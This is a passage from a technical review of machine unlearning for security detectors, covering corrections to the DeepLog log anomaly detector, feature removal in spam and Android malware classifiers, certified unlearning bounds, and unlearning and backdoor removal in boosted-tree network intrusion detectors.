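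Normal events suffer because they share much of their structure with the event to forget. According to an abstract carried by Tech Jack Solutions, unconstrained gradient ascent often fails because the forget set and the retain set are statistically dependent, so an update cannot change one without affecting the other. In the extreme case, nothing in the detector's input separates the event to forget from normal events. *LogNEO* (2026) describes a log detector that reads only sequences of log keys, as DeepLog does here. In a manual check of 50 anomalous Hadoop sessions that it missed, about 71% were disk failures that appeared as abnormal block counts, with no unexpected type of event. If a faulty session and a normal one have the same keys, they get the same loss, and no update to the weights can flag one without the other, so the detector needs a new input. Few of the misses in Du and colleagues'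 test could have been of this kind, since only 32 remained at the end.

### The comparison with retraining

Du and colleagues also compared the updated detector with one retrained from scratch, using the Hadoop logs and a threshold of 10⁻⁵. They tested the final version of each on the entire test set.

| | Time | False positives | Missed anomalies | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original detector | – | 877 | 922 | 0.947 |
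| Retrained | 1,736 seconds | 21 | 2,236 | 0.928 |
| Unlearning and relearning | 1.12 seconds | 157 | 32 | 0.994 |

One complete retraining with all the new data took 1,736 seconds, about 1,550 times as long as the 1.12-second average for a single update. But the streaming test at this threshold needed many updates, because each of its 217 false positives and 216 misses triggered one. Those 433 updates would take roughly 485 seconds in total, making them about 3.6 times faster than one retraining at the end. Retraining after every reported error would have taken almost nine days. Updating therefore saves a lot of time if an operator wants every correction to take effect at once, but only a modest amount if retraining at the end of the period is enough.

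The difference in accuracy also can't show whether editing a model is better than retraining one. The retrained detector could learn from the reported false positives but not from the missed anomalies, because its training method accepts only normal data. With more behaviour to treat as normal, it missed more than twice as many anomalies as the original detector. Its lower F1 score is probably due mostly to this lack of labelled anomalies. A fairer comparison would have used a model trained from scratch on both the normal data and the reported anomalies, perhaps with the same bounded loss.

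The final test set also included the events used for the updates. This favours both detectors, though the retrained one only on false positives. The effect is too small to reverse the result. If all 433 of those events counted as errors, the updated detector would have 374 false positives and 248 misses, and its F1 score would still be about 0.98. Du and colleagues also tested a version updated only on the first ten hours of logs. It made 443 errors on the full test set, compared with 1,799 for the original detector and 189 after all the updates. Much of the improvement therefore carried over to later logs.

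However, carrying over was easy in these logs. According to *OMLog* (2024), they span only 38.7 hours, contain few types of log entry and do not evolve over time. Du and colleagues give the length as 48 hours, and their formal problem statement also assumes a stationary distribution, meaning that what counts as normal does not change. The experiment is good evidence that analysts' reports can correct a detector whose first training was incomplete, but much weaker evidence about drift.

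### What happened on longer records

Han, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Anomaly Detection in the Open World*, tested the method on 214 days of logs from a supercomputer, using code obtained from Du and colleagues. They trained DeepLog on early logs, updated it once with labels for at most 30% of a later sample, and tested it on other logs from the same period. The update reduced missed anomalies from 135 to 105 but raised false positives from 2,404 to 3,350, which lowered F1 from 0.74 to 0.68. The next two test dates also showed fewer misses and more false positives after updating.

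Han and colleagues were promoting a rival method, OWAD, and tested under harsher conditions than the original study. Du and colleagues assume that the expert reports every error and that the model changes immediately. Han and colleagues instead labelled the events closest to the detection threshold, which may not have been the most useful ones. When they allowed repeated updates and labelled everything, the unlearning method did much better, although OWAD still beat it in most cases. The results nonetheless agree with the earlier runs in which unlearning alone reduced misses but increased false alarms.

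Han and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the penalty. It protects whatever the memory set contains, including behaviour that used to be normal and no longer is. After a software update, for example, services on a server may start in a different order, and the penalty holds the detector to the old one. OWAD keeps the same kind of penalty but gives each old event a weight between 0 and 1 according to how well it still represents current activity. Knowledge that supports only outdated events then becomes cheap to overwrite. (Other methods go further and unlearn whole batches of old data.)

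Du and colleagues' method reached an AUC of 0.52 and OWAD reached 0.75 when a detector first trained on network traffic from 2007 was tested on traffic from 2013. AUC is the probability that a detector ranks a random attack as more suspicious than a random normal event, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Du and colleagues' method still scored 0.52 when given the events that OWAD had selected for labelling, so the difference came from the choice of what to forget.

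Researchers have also tried turning something familiar into an anomaly in image recognition. In *Don't Break the Boundary*, Peng, Shao and colleagues (2026) removed 20 of 100 classes from a network that should also recognise when an image belongs to no class it knows. When set to accept 95% of the images it did know, the network accepted 54.1% of unrelated images as familiar after plain gradient ascent, up from 41.0%. Their method, which reduced the share to 36.8%, pushes the forgotten images away from all the remaining classes. The push is a weighted average of the gradients for those classes, so unlike the gradient in plain ascent, it can't grow without limit. The experiment used everyday pictures rather than security data, but it supports Du and colleagues' view that gradient ascent needs some restraint.

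Other work on anomaly detectors has gone back to unlearning data that the model was trained on. *A Survey on Machine Unlearning* (2024) lists a framework called CLPU that builds on sharding. Fan (2023), in *Machine learning and unlearning for IoT anomaly detection*, developed a method that groups the training data so that detectors for internet-connected devices can update quickly.

### Who reports the missed attacks

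Some recent intrusion detectors focus on false positives, which analysts see because each one raises an alert. *METANOIA* (2025) uses incremental learning to reduce the false positives that drift causes. *IDSForge* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the normal traffic to each server as a set of rules. Each rule gives ranges for several features, such as an average packet length between 120 and 860 bytes, and traffic that fits no rule triggers an alert. When confirmed false positives become too frequent, the system fine-tunes its network on them and on artificial normal traffic generated from the existing rules, so it does not need to store the old traffic.

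A missed attack in such a system must fit at least one rule, which an operator can find and then narrow or delete. This achieves what Du and colleagues seek with gradient ascent, and the operator can see exactly what has changed. But Fu and colleagues warn that direct edits may create conflicts between rules and discard normal behaviour that the detector had learned.

A missed attack produces no alert, so somebody has to discover it by other means before these corrections can start. Labelling is expensive even for ordinary traffic. In *Mateen*, Alotaibi and Maffeis (2024) designed their network detector to adapt with labels for only 1% of incoming samples, whereas Du and colleagues assume in their streaming tests that an expert catches every mistake.

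The labels must also be free of tampering. Du and colleagues consider sabotage unlikely, because the people who supply the labels rely on the detector. That argument fails if an intruder gains access to the labelling system. *Robust Industrial Cyber Physical Classification Using Neuromorphic Temporal Embeddings* (2026) describes an experiment by Paphitis and colleagues on intrusion detectors for power grids, in which an attacker relabels part of one class of attack before a scheduled retraining. False labels on 10% to 20% of that class made the detectors much worse at recognising it but barely changed their overall accuracy. An intruder could exploit relearning in a similar way, by reporting real attacks as false positives to train the detector to accept them.

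## Removing named features from spam and Android malware classifiers (2023)

A naive Bayes filter can drop a feature such as an old web address by discarding its counts, but most other classifiers fit all their weights together. Warnecke and colleagues released a method for such models in 2021 and presented it at a security conference in 2023. It estimates how changing a feature or label in the training data would have changed the weights, then applies that change in a single step.

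### Why sharding does not help here

Sharding saves time only when some shards contain none of the changed samples, and Warnecke and colleagues calculated how soon that stops being true. If *n* changed samples fall at random among *s* shards, the probability that every shard contains at least one of them is

*p*(*n*) = Σᵢ (−1)ⁱ C(*s*, *i*) (1 − *i*/*s*)ⁿ,

where *i* runs from 0 to *s* and C(*s*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* shards. With 20 shards, the probability is about 16% for 50 samples and 99% for 150. The size of the training set does not appear in the formula, so 150 affected apps are enough to force a complete retraining even if the detector learned from 40,000. A web address found in 1% of those apps would affect 400.

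### Replacing a feature and revoking it

Replacing a feature means overwriting its value in chosen samples, for example to correct the age in one customer's record. Revoking a feature removes it from the model, as an operator would want for an indicator that has lost its meaning. Revocation is awkward for a method that adjusts existing weights, because a model with one feature fewer also has fewer weights, which no longer correspond one-to-one with the old ones.

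To remove a feature, Warnecke and colleagues set it to zero in every training sample. In a linear model, a feature that is always zero adds nothing to the score, whatever its weight, so training gives the other features the same weights as it would without that feature. The operator can compute the update for the zeroed data and then delete the input. The same argument holds for any model that starts by taking weighted sums of its inputs, which includes many neural networks.

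A much simpler method is to leave the data unchanged and set the feature's weight to zero in the trained model. *Unlearning to Protect* (2026) does this in a security model for internet-connected devices by zeroing every first-layer weight attached to the unwanted feature. The feature then no longer affects the model's output, but the other weights keep the values they learned when the feature was included.

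Suppose four malicious apps all contain an old web address and all request permission to send texts. Scores start at zero this time, and training minimises ½(score − 1)² for each app plus a penalty of half the sum of the squared weights. Training gives each feature a weight of 0.44. New malware that requests the permission but no longer contains the address scores 0.44 both before and after the operator zeroes the address's weight. Retraining without the address raises the permission's weight to 0.80, so the same malware scores 0.80. Zeroing a weight changes the scores only of apps that contain the feature, whereas full unlearning could also help the detector catch malware that no longer contains it.

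### The two updates

Let *Z* be the affected samples in their original form, *Z̃* the corrected versions and *θ** the trained weights. The first-order update changes the weights by

Δ = −*τ* (Σ ∇ℓ(*z̃*, *θ**) − Σ ∇ℓ(*z*, *θ**)),

where the first sum runs over the corrected samples, the second over the originals, and ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss on one sample. The first sum moves the weights towards fitting the corrected samples, as ordinary training would. The second moves them away from the originals, as gradient ascent would. Samples that the operator leaves unchanged do not enter either sum. The unlearning rate *τ* sets the size of the step, and the operator has to tune it against some measure of success.

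The second-order update needs no such tuning, because it replaces *τ* with the inverse of a matrix *H*:

Δ = −*H*⁻¹ (Σ ∇ℓ(*z̃*, *θ**) − Σ ∇ℓ(*z*, *θ**)).

*H* is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss, and it measures how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Reaching the new minimum takes a small step where the loss curves sharply and a longer one where it is nearly flat. Statisticians use the same calculation, known as influence functions, to estimate how strongly a single data point affects a fitted model.

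A model with one weight, *θ*, can be worked through by hand. Suppose it has three training points (*x*, *y*): (1, 1), (1, 1) and (1, 0). The total loss is the sum of ½(*θx* − *y*)² over these points, plus a penalty of ½*θ*². Its slope is (*θ* − 1) + (*θ* − 1) + *θ* + *θ* = 4*θ* − 2, which is zero at *θ* = 0.5. The second derivative, here a single number, is 4.

Now suppose the third label was wrong and should have been 1. At *θ* = 0.5, the gradient is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 on the corrected point and 0.5 on the original point. The difference is −1, so the second-order update is −(−1)/4 = +0.25 and the new weight is 0.75. Retraining on the corrected data also gives 0.75.

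The update is less accurate when the first point's *x* is set to zero. The corrected point has a gradient of 0 and the original had −0.5, so the update is −0.5/4 = −0.125 and the weight becomes 0.375, whereas retraining gives 0.333. Correcting a label doesn't change the curvature of this loss, but setting this *x* to zero lowers it from 4 to 3. With the new curvature, the update is −0.5/3 and the weight becomes 0.333, which matches retraining.

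This detail can determine whether the edit is useful. In the example of the address and the permission, the old curvature would give the permission a weight of 1.63, about twice the 0.80 that retraining gives, while the new curvature would match retraining exactly. Warnecke and colleagues' printed formula defines the Hessian on the original data, but the algorithm in their technical report samples from the corrected data, and their proofs also use the corrected data's curvature, so an operator should follow the algorithm.

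*Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds* (2026) confirms that one step of this kind is exact when a model uses squared error and a squared penalty. Spam and malware classifiers more often use logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability. The curvature of its loss changes with the weights, so a single step is only approximate.

The Hessian has a row and a column for every weight. For a malware classifier with 2,081 features, it has about 4.3 million entries, which an ordinary computer handles easily. For a network with 3.3 million weights, it would have about 11 trillion. Warnecke and colleagues therefore approximate the product of the inverse Hessian and the gradients without storing the matrix, and later work on intrusion detectors uses faster approximations.

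They also present the method as suitable when the original data are no longer available, but Peng et al. (2026), in *OSR*, a paper on removing labels from classifiers, list access to the original training data among its requirements. The first-order update needs only the affected samples, but for a common feature those may be a large part of the data. The second-order update also needs the Hessian. An operator could store it before deleting the data, but it would describe the uncorrected data, which would lead to the error described above.

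### What a certificate guarantees

Certified unlearning limits how much the likely results of an approximate edit can differ from those of retraining. Training and unlearning both include some deliberate randomness, so each can produce a range of models. A method is *ε*-certified if, for any set of possible models, the probability that unlearning produces a model in that set is between *e*^−*ε* and *e*^*ε* times the probability that retraining does. At *ε* = 0.1, the two probabilities differ by at most about 10%. A weaker version allows a further difference of *δ*, such as 0.01. When *ε* and *δ* are small, someone who inspects the weights can't reliably tell which procedure produced them.

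The proof relies on the gradient residual, the gradient of the total loss on the corrected data at the edited weights. If the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards everywhere and so has a single lowest point, the residual is zero only at the retrained model. In the one-weight example with the first *x* set to zero, the residual is 3*θ* − 1. It is 0.5 before the edit, 0.125 at a weight of 0.375 and zero at the retrained weight of 0.333.

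Even a small residual could reveal something about the removed data, so the operator hides it with noise. During the original training, the operator adds a term *b*ᵀ*θ* to the loss, where *b* is a random vector, and this shifts the final weights slightly. Warnecke and colleagues set the noise level to *σ* = *βc*/*ε*, where *β* is an upper bound on the residual and *c* = √(2 ln(1.5/*δ*)). For *ε* = 0.1 and *δ* = 0.01, *σ* is about 32 times *β*. They estimated *β* by trying 100 combinations of features, so the guarantee in their experiments depends on whether those trials came close to the worst case.

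For the second-order update, the theoretical bound grows with the square of the number of affected samples. Dividing the samples into ten batches and updating once per batch should therefore cut the total bound to about a tenth. When Warnecke and colleagues tried this, the residuals fell sharply, especially on the two datasets with few features, and accuracy improved slightly. The ten updates took ten times as long as a single one because each needs a new Hessian.

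A detector that needs frequent corrections must be edited repeatedly. *Error Accumulation in Second-Order Sequential Machine Unlearning* (2026) distinguishes between two kinds of operators who make repeated deletions. Some may keep a hidden copy of the model without noise and start the next deletion from it, while others must start from the noisy model they last published.

### Removing names from a spam filter and URLs from a malware detector

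Warnecke and colleagues trained logistic regression models on 80% of each of four datasets and tested them on the other 20%. The Spam data have 33,716 emails and 4,902 features, which record the words in each email. The Malware data have 49,226 Android apps and 2,081 features, and come from the work on Drebin, an early Android malware detector. According to *LAMD* (2025), Drebin describes each app by nine types of data, such as the permissions and system functions it uses, and classifies it with a linear model. The other two datasets, on income and diabetes, have 81 and 8 features.

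The researchers removed personal names from the Spam model and URLs found in the apps from the Malware model. Because they had no known privacy leak to repair, they tested 100 random combinations of these features and averaged the results. On Spam, Malware and the diabetes data, the second-order update left a residual about a tenth the size of those left by the first-order update, by fine-tuning and by a model trained with noise and not updated afterward.

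With noise set for *ε* = 0.1 and *δ* = 0.01, the second-order update kept accuracy close to that of retraining for up to about 60 features. The first-order update and fine-tuning lost accuracy quickly at 20 features or fewer. Beyond 60, the second-order update also lost accuracy, severely so on Spam and Malware, where removing a feature affects many samples and so requires more noise. Sharding did worst on these two datasets, which Warnecke and colleagues attribute to unstable majority votes.

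Most of that loss comes from noise added to provide a guarantee that a security team may not need. The noise protects people whose data the model might reveal. An operator who wants a detector to stop using an outdated address seldom minds if somebody can work out that the detector once used it, so the operator can leave the noise out. In a separate test without noise, Warnecke and colleagues removed up to 120 features from logistic regression and from neural networks with two hidden layers of 100 units. Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point on every dataset with either update.

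That result is less impressive than it looks, because a random set of names or URLs may have contributed very little to the classification, in which case an unedited model would also have kept its accuracy. The residual shows that the second-order update came close to retraining in the linear models, but it does not provide this check for the neural networks, whose loss is not convex.

### The time saved

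The table gives average times for removing 100 features from the Malware classifier. The third column lists the speed-ups Warnecke and colleagues reported, and the fourth lists the speed-ups calculated from their times.

| Method | Time | Printed speed-up | Speed-up from the times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 6.82 seconds | – | – |
| Sharding, 5 shards | 1.51 seconds | 2× | 4.5× |
| Fine-tuning | 1.03 seconds | 6× | 6.6× |
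| Second-order update | 0.63 seconds | 4× | 10.8× |
| First-order update | 0.02 seconds | 90× | about 340× |

Only the fine-tuning figure roughly matches, and the paper's text swaps the speed-ups of fine-tuning and sharding. The times are probably more reliable, although either column could contain an error.

On Spam, the second-order update was slower than retraining, taking 5.42 seconds compared with 1.52. Spam has 4,902 features, so its Hessian has more than five times as many entries as the one for Malware. Warnecke and colleagues list a time of 0.04 milliseconds and a speed-up of 38× for the first-order update on Spam, but these figures agree only if the time was 0.04 seconds.

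Inverting the Hessian takes about 90% of the second-order update's time on Malware. An operator can compute the inverse once and reuse it for later requests, with some loss of accuracy. But retraining on Malware takes only seven seconds, so no alternative is needed there, and the guarantee does not cover the large neural networks for which the time saved would matter.

One of the neural networks tested was a text generator that had memorised a telephone number planted in its training data. The first-order update removed the number about a thousand times faster than retraining, and the second-order update removed it 28 times faster. Fine-tuning on corrected text kept accuracy high, so it would have looked best to an operator who checked only accuracy, but the number could still be recovered in many runs.

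### Repairing flipped labels

The experiment closest to an attack on a detector used CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes. Warnecke and colleagues swapped some labels between pairs of classes, so that some cats were labeled as trucks and vice versa. The swaps lowered the accuracy of a network with 1.8 million weights by about 10% on average, from 87% on clean data. They then used the updates to restore the correct labels in batches of 512, changing only the network's final layers.

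With 2,500 flipped labels, the two updates and fine-tuning all brought accuracy close to the original. The results got steadily worse as the number of flipped labels grew, and at 10,000, a fifth of the training images, none of the three could repair the damage. This may be because the earlier layers had also learned from the wrong labels and the updates did not change them. Sharding was unaffected by the number of flipped labels because it retrained every shard on the corrected data, but it had the lowest accuracy in the experiment and saved no time.

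The first-order update and fine-tuning took about 10 seconds, the second-order update 20.8 seconds, and retraining more than 15 minutes. In a further test with 5,000 flipped labels, increasing the network from 1.8 million to 42 million weights left accuracy about the same and raised the running time roughly in proportion. The updates therefore work better for large networks than for large corrections.

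These savings are substantial, but fine-tuning achieved them too. Warnecke and colleagues recommend either fine-tuning or the first-order update for this task. An operator who has the correct labels can therefore repair the damage from a moderate attack without a special method. The case for unlearning is stronger when the operator must show that specific information has been removed, as with the telephone number.

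### Limits and later methods

Warnecke and colleagues say their method can handle changes to hundreds of features and thousands of labels, but not to millions of data points. They can certify the result only for strongly convex losses, and someone has to know in advance what to remove. Later researchers have made progress on scale and certification, mostly for deleting samples.

Wang and Wang (2025), in *Forgetting Any Data at Any Time*, do certify the removal of features. They study models that several organisations train together, each holding different features of the same samples. Every organisation computes a partial score from its own features, and a coordinator adds the scores up. To remove some features, the coordinator subtracts their contribution from the stored totals, and the organisations then continue training from the corrected totals. The guarantee again requires a strongly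 convex loss. (Guo and Cao (2026), in *A Robust Certified Machine Unlearning Method Under Distribution Shift*, also cite Cer-FeaUn, a 2025 method for certified feature unlearning in the same setting.)

Wang and Wang used the same Malware data, divided its 2,081 features among 16 simulated organisations and removed one organisation that held 520 of them. With logistic regression, accuracy was 97.9% after both unlearning and retraining. Unlearning took 50 passes through the data and retraining took 209, but they had capped unlearning at 50 passes and retraining at 400, so the difference partly reflects their settings. They suspect that, in datasets with many features, the removed ones carried little information.

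Their results on the diabetes data support that suspicion. Removing two of eight features from a neural network reduced its accuracy to 63.6%, compared with 74.0% for retraining. The dataset has only 768 patients, so the figures are rough. Still, a threat indicator that a detector relied on heavily is more like one of these eight features than like a random URL among two thousand.

Guo and Cao look at another weakness of the second-order update. Earlier certificates assume that the deleted samples are a random selection of the training data. When deletions are concentrated in one group, the weights must change more, so a single-step update is less accurate and the certificate requires more noise. In their CIFAR-10 test with concentrated deletions, an existing one-step method scored 9.3 points of F1 below retraining. Their own method, which takes several steps and limits each to the region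 where the approximation is reliable, came within 3.2 points. Each method was compared with a different retrained model, which may explain part of the gap. Removing outdated indicators would tend to produce concentrated changes, since an address that belonged to one malware family appears mostly in that family's apps.

A large number of features also makes removal harder. Zou, Auddy and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings*, prove that when the number of weights grows in proportion to the number of samples, one step is not enough but two are. *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions* (2025) analyses a single step under a different definition of certification, so the two results are not directly comparable. *Less Noise, Same Certificate* (2026) reduces the noise by fitting it to the remaining data.

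*Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues, 2025) drops the requirement that the loss be convex. Its method fine-tunes the network on the retained data while adding noise, and the noise provides the guarantee whatever the shape of the loss. The method removes samples, not features, and the operator must still have the retained data.

### What a test on stale threat indicators would need

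In all of these experiments, Warnecke and colleagues chose names and URLs for removal because they were plausible privacy risks, not because attackers had stopped using them. They counted the edit as a success if accuracy stayed close to that of a retrained model. An operator dealing with drift would want the edited detector to do better on new malware than the original, which is a much harder standard.

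Such a test would have to train the detector on apps up to a certain date and test it on newer ones. The operator would have to choose which indicators to remove using only what was known at that date. *TIF* (2025) has a suitable design, since it trains Android detectors on apps from 2014 and then examines how they age. One of its comparison methods limits the detector's use of features that are unstable over time. If this method works as well as removing those features later, the operator has less need for unlearning.

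Operators must also choose which indicators to remove. *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time* (2026) introduces a measure of how stable a detector's most informative features remain, and finds that it closely follows detection performance. A measure like this could help operators find outdated features. But the study also found that the best retraining policies preserve or refresh the informative features, and it approached the results of full labelling with 10% of the labels. Unlearning would have to offer an advantage over retraining with few labels as well as over full retraining.

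The evaluation should also compare the edited detector with simpler alternatives: the unedited detector, one with the stale weights set to zero, and one fine-tuned on a few recent apps. If zeroing the weights does just as well, adjusting the other weights has added nothing. If fine-tuning does better, training on new examples helped the detector more than unlearning did.

Another difficulty is that a neural network that has always recognised a malware family by its web address might never have learned the behaviour that would identify the family without it. *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?* (Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich, 2026) gives a mathematical example of a similar problem, in which a model can use an easy shortcut or a subtler pattern. The pattern points one way in most of the data and the opposite way in a small group, with strengths chosen so that the two cancel out,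 and a model trained on all the data learns only the shortcut. Once the small group is deleted, a retrained model learns the pattern and relies on the shortcut less and less. Unlearning by training on random labels for the deleted group leaves the model dependent on the shortcut when the group is small. Gradient ascent eventually switches the model to the pattern, but it can take almost as long as retraining.

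Finally, the test should include old malware, in case attackers recycle it, as Mishra and Stamp suspected. The results would need to separate any old malware that the edited detector now misses from the false alarms that the edit prevents.

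## Unlearning in network intrusion detectors (2026)

The updates of Warnecke and colleagues use the gradient of the loss, which suits models with adjustable weights. Many network intrusion detectors instead use decision trees, which sort traffic through a series of yes-or-no tests. These detectors need other unlearning methods.

### Traffic tables and boosted trees

Network monitoring tools summarise each connection as one table row, called a flow record. A typical record gives the number of packets, the volume of data, the duration and statistics such as average packet size. Tree-based models still dominate on such tables, according to Bouke, Sayeed and colleagues (2026) in *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection*. *Evaluating Tabular Representation Learning for Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) lists random forests and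 XGBoost among the usual choices.

In *Are We Shooting Flies with Cannons?*, Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani (2026) compared XGBoost with a neural network designed for tabular data. They trained both on about 875,000 flows from an experimental 5G network and tested them on another 243,174. XGBoost made 65 errors and the neural network made 134. On a laptop processor, training and testing took 76 seconds for XGBoost and almost 14 minutes for the neural network. Unlearning would therefore save little time compared with retraining XGBoost.

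XGBoost uses boosting, in which each new tree is trained to correct the errors of the trees before it, and the detector adds up their outputs. Suppose the training data contain 10 short connections, 8 of them attacks, and 10 long ones, 2 of them attacks. The first tree scores short connections 0.8 and long ones 0.2. Only five connections are busy, meaning that they send more than 1,000 packets, and all five are attacks. Four of them are short and one is long, so the first tree's scores for them are too low by 0.32 on average. The second tree therefore adds 0.32 for busy connections and subtracts 0.11 for the rest. A long, busy connection now scores 0.2 + 0.32 = 0.52, so a detector with a threshold of 0.5 flags it, although it would have missed it with the first tree alone.

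### Why gradient edits do not carry over

When a tree is built, the training program picks the question with the largest gain:

gain = *G*₁²/*C*₁ + *G*₂²/*C*₂ − *G*²/*C*.

*G* is the sum of the loss's first derivatives over all the samples, and *C* is the sum of its second derivatives. The subscripts 1 and 2 mark the samples for which the answer is yes and no, respectively. With squared error, *C* is the number of samples. In the example, splitting on whether a connection is short gives a gain of 1.80, and splitting on whether it is busy gives 1.67, so the first tree splits on length.

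Analysts then discover that four of the short attacks, none of them busy, are fakes that an intruder added to the data. Without them, the gains are 0.82 for length and 2.84 for busyness, so a retrained detector would split on busyness first. The old detector scored the two harmless connections that are short and not busy at 0.8 − 0.11 = 0.69 and raised false alarms. The retrained detector would score them at about 0.06.

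A gradient edit cannot make this switch. A tree treats all values on the same side of a threshold alike, so moving the threshold slightly usually changes no scores, and the gradient is zero. When the threshold passes a sample, that sample's score jumps. Gradients could still adjust a tree's output values, but not its splits. Changing one tree also means modifying all the later ones, because each tree was trained on the errors of those before it, as Lin, Chung and colleagues (2025) point out in *Online Gradient Boosting Decision Tree*.

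### Editing trees in place

Lin and colleagues' own method stores the sums used to calculate the gain of every question the program considered. To delete samples, it subtracts their contributions from these sums, much as Cao and Yang subtracted counts, and then ranks the questions again. It keeps the current question if it is still among the top tenth, and otherwise rebuilds the tree from that point down. Keeping a question that is no longer the best saves time but makes the result approximate.

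The largest test used 5.5 million records from particle physics. Deleting one record took 3.4 seconds, and deleting 1% of them took 81 seconds. Retraining took 211 seconds with LightGBM, a popular program for boosted trees. A program running on a graphics processor retrained in 14 seconds, but its model got 47% of the test records wrong, compared with 27% for the others. On text data with 47,236 features, the method needed 186 gigabytes of memory because of its stored sums, while LightGBM needed 3. This would be a serious obstacle for a malware detector with tens of thousands of features.

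The same procedure can add samples, including samples of a class the model has never seen. When Lin and colleagues added classes one at a time, accuracy stayed almost the same as with retraining. An operator could in principle use the procedure to make a model forget bad data and then, in a separate step, learn a new type of attack. However, none of the tests used security data.

*FUTURE* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) makes it possible to use gradients by replacing each yes-or-no test in the trees with a smooth probability, so that a connection just below a threshold counts as, say, 45% yes. The method adjusts the thresholds until the model is as uncertain as possible about the forget set while its predictions on the retain set stay the same, then copies the new thresholds back into the original trees. With 40% of the data deleted, the model kept about 95% of its original AUC on income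 and diabetes records. But the method doesn't change which feature each test uses, so the first tree in the example above would still test length.

### XGBoost-Forget

*Machine Unlearning for the XGBoost Model with Network Intrusion Datasets* (Magalhães, Maia and colleagues, 2026) presents XGBoost-Forget, which applies sharding and slicing to boosted trees. Each shard's XGBoost model grows new trees for every slice. To remove a flow, the method discards all the trees in the affected shard from that flow's slice onward and trains replacements on the remaining data, rather than editing existing trees. Slicing works here, unlike with random forests, because a boosted model can grow more trees.

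Magalhães and colleagues tested the method on two network traffic datasets. IoT-23 contains recordings from internet-connected devices, some infected with malware, and GeNIS comes from attacks staged on a simulated network. The detector classified flows as malicious or benign. The researchers used five shards with one or three slices each and removed 0.01% of the training flows.

The researchers also planted a backdoor, a hidden pattern that makes a model give the answer an attacker wants. They set three features to chosen values in every flow due for removal and gave those flows the same label. The backdoor's success rate is the share of test flows on which the pattern still works.

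| | IoT-23 | GeNIS |
|---|---|---|
| Training flows | 692,080 | 2,244,934 |
| Flows removed | about 69 | about 224 |
| Accuracy, original model | 98.17% | 99.98% |
| Accuracy, retrained model | 98.18% | 99.98% |
| Accuracy after unlearning, 1 slice / 3 slices | 98.25% / 98.29% | 99.98% / 99.98% |
| Time to retrain | 5.29 seconds | 3.99 seconds |
| Time to unlearn, 1 slice / 3 slices | 2.12 / 1.36 seconds | 0.74 / 0.50 seconds |
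| Backdoor success, original model | 100% | 100% |
| Backdoor success, retrained model | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| Backdoor success, all five shards, before → after (1 slice) | 7.4% → 6.2% | 1.6% → 1.6% |
| Backdoor success, infected shard alone, before → after (1 slice) | 100% → 1.0% | 100% → 1.6% |

Unlearning was 2.5 to 8 times faster than retraining but saved at most four seconds. Magalhães and colleagues also compared their method with sharded neural networks, which took 8 to 35 seconds to unlearn the same flows. That is longer than retraining XGBoost from scratch, so the choice of model saved more time than unlearning did.

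Even these savings depend on which shards held the removed flows. Magalhães and colleagues deliberately put them all in one shard, the best case for sharding. If 69 flows were spread at random among five shards, every shard would almost certainly contain some. Rebuilding all five one after another, at 2.12 seconds each, would take 10.6 seconds on IoT-23, twice as long as ordinary retraining. On GeNIS it would take 3.7 seconds, hardly less than retraining. An operator could get closer to the tested case by giving each network sensor its own shard, so that a corrupted sensor affects only one shard. But each sub-model would then be trained on only part of the network.

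The placement also meant that the backdoor seldom worked even before unlearning, because the four clean shards outvoted the infected one. An attacker who scattered the poisoned flows might infect all five shards, but the experiment does not test this. The clearest evidence of forgetting comes from the infected shard on its own, where the backdoor's success rate fell from 100% to about 1% on both datasets. With three slices on IoT-23, it fell only to 10.5%. The rebuilt trees were not trained on the poisoned flows, so the remaining successes were probably ordinary mistakes on flows with unusual values, which the retrained model also made.

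Magalhães and colleagues also measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two models give the same probabilities. They expected a value near 1 between the original and unlearned models, but the results were all below 0.001. That expectation seems mistaken, because retraining without 69 of 692,080 flows barely changes a detector's answers on ordinary traffic. A value near 1 would therefore have meant that unlearning had badly damaged the model.

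XGBoost-Forget removes samples, not classes or features. *SecureCut* (2023), a method for boosted trees that several organisations train together, can delete both samples and features.

Magalhães and colleagues did not add a new type of attack after the deletion. Training extra trees on new attacks would be a natural way to do this, but it would require labelled examples. When Bouke and colleagues tested tree-based detectors on attack families missing from the training data, the detection rate fell to zero. The F1 score weighted by class size still exceeded 0.998, so an operator who watched only that score would not have noticed the failure.

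### Reusing one calculation for related samples

Detectors that do have weights can use the inverse-Hessian update described earlier, but it needs a new calculation for every removal. In *Correlation-Guided Fast Machine Unlearning via Hessian Analysis*, Thakur, Gupta and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this when samples are alike by doing the full calculation for one sample and reusing it for the others. Their examples are a spam filter that must forget a compromised sender, whose messages tend to share words, and an intrusion detector that has learned from a corrupted sensor, whose faulty records may share the same error.

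Let *w*₀ be the original weights and *w*₁ the weights after the first removal. To remove a second, similar sample, the method takes another step in the same direction:

*w*₂ = *w*₁ + [(1 + *α*)/(1 − *s*)](*w*₁ − *w*₀).

Here *α* is the correlation between the two samples' features, which ranges from −1 to 1. The number *s* measures how strongly the first sample influenced the model, and it is usually small when there are many samples.

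The multiplier appears to be too large. Suppose a model has one weight, which learns the average of 100 readings. Ninety-eight of them are 0, and a corrupted sensor reported the other two as 1, so the weight is 0.02. A full update for the first bad reading lowers it to 0.0102, and a second lowers it to 0.0002. Retraining without either reading would give 0. The two bad readings are identical, so *α* is 1 and the multiplier is about 2. Using the shortcut for the second removal therefore gives −0.0096, which is almost as far from 0 as the weight was before that removal.

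The error comes from a step in the derivation that uses the curvature of the total loss instead of the curvature for a single sample. This adds the 1 to *α*, so even a sample uncorrelated with the first gets a step at least as long as the first step.

The correlation also ignores labels, which is a more practical difficulty. If a corrupted sensor recorded two nearly identical flows and labelled one malicious and the other benign, training on them would have moved the weights in opposite directions. Removing them should also require opposite updates, but the multiplier is never negative, so the shortcut moves the weights in the same direction for both flows.

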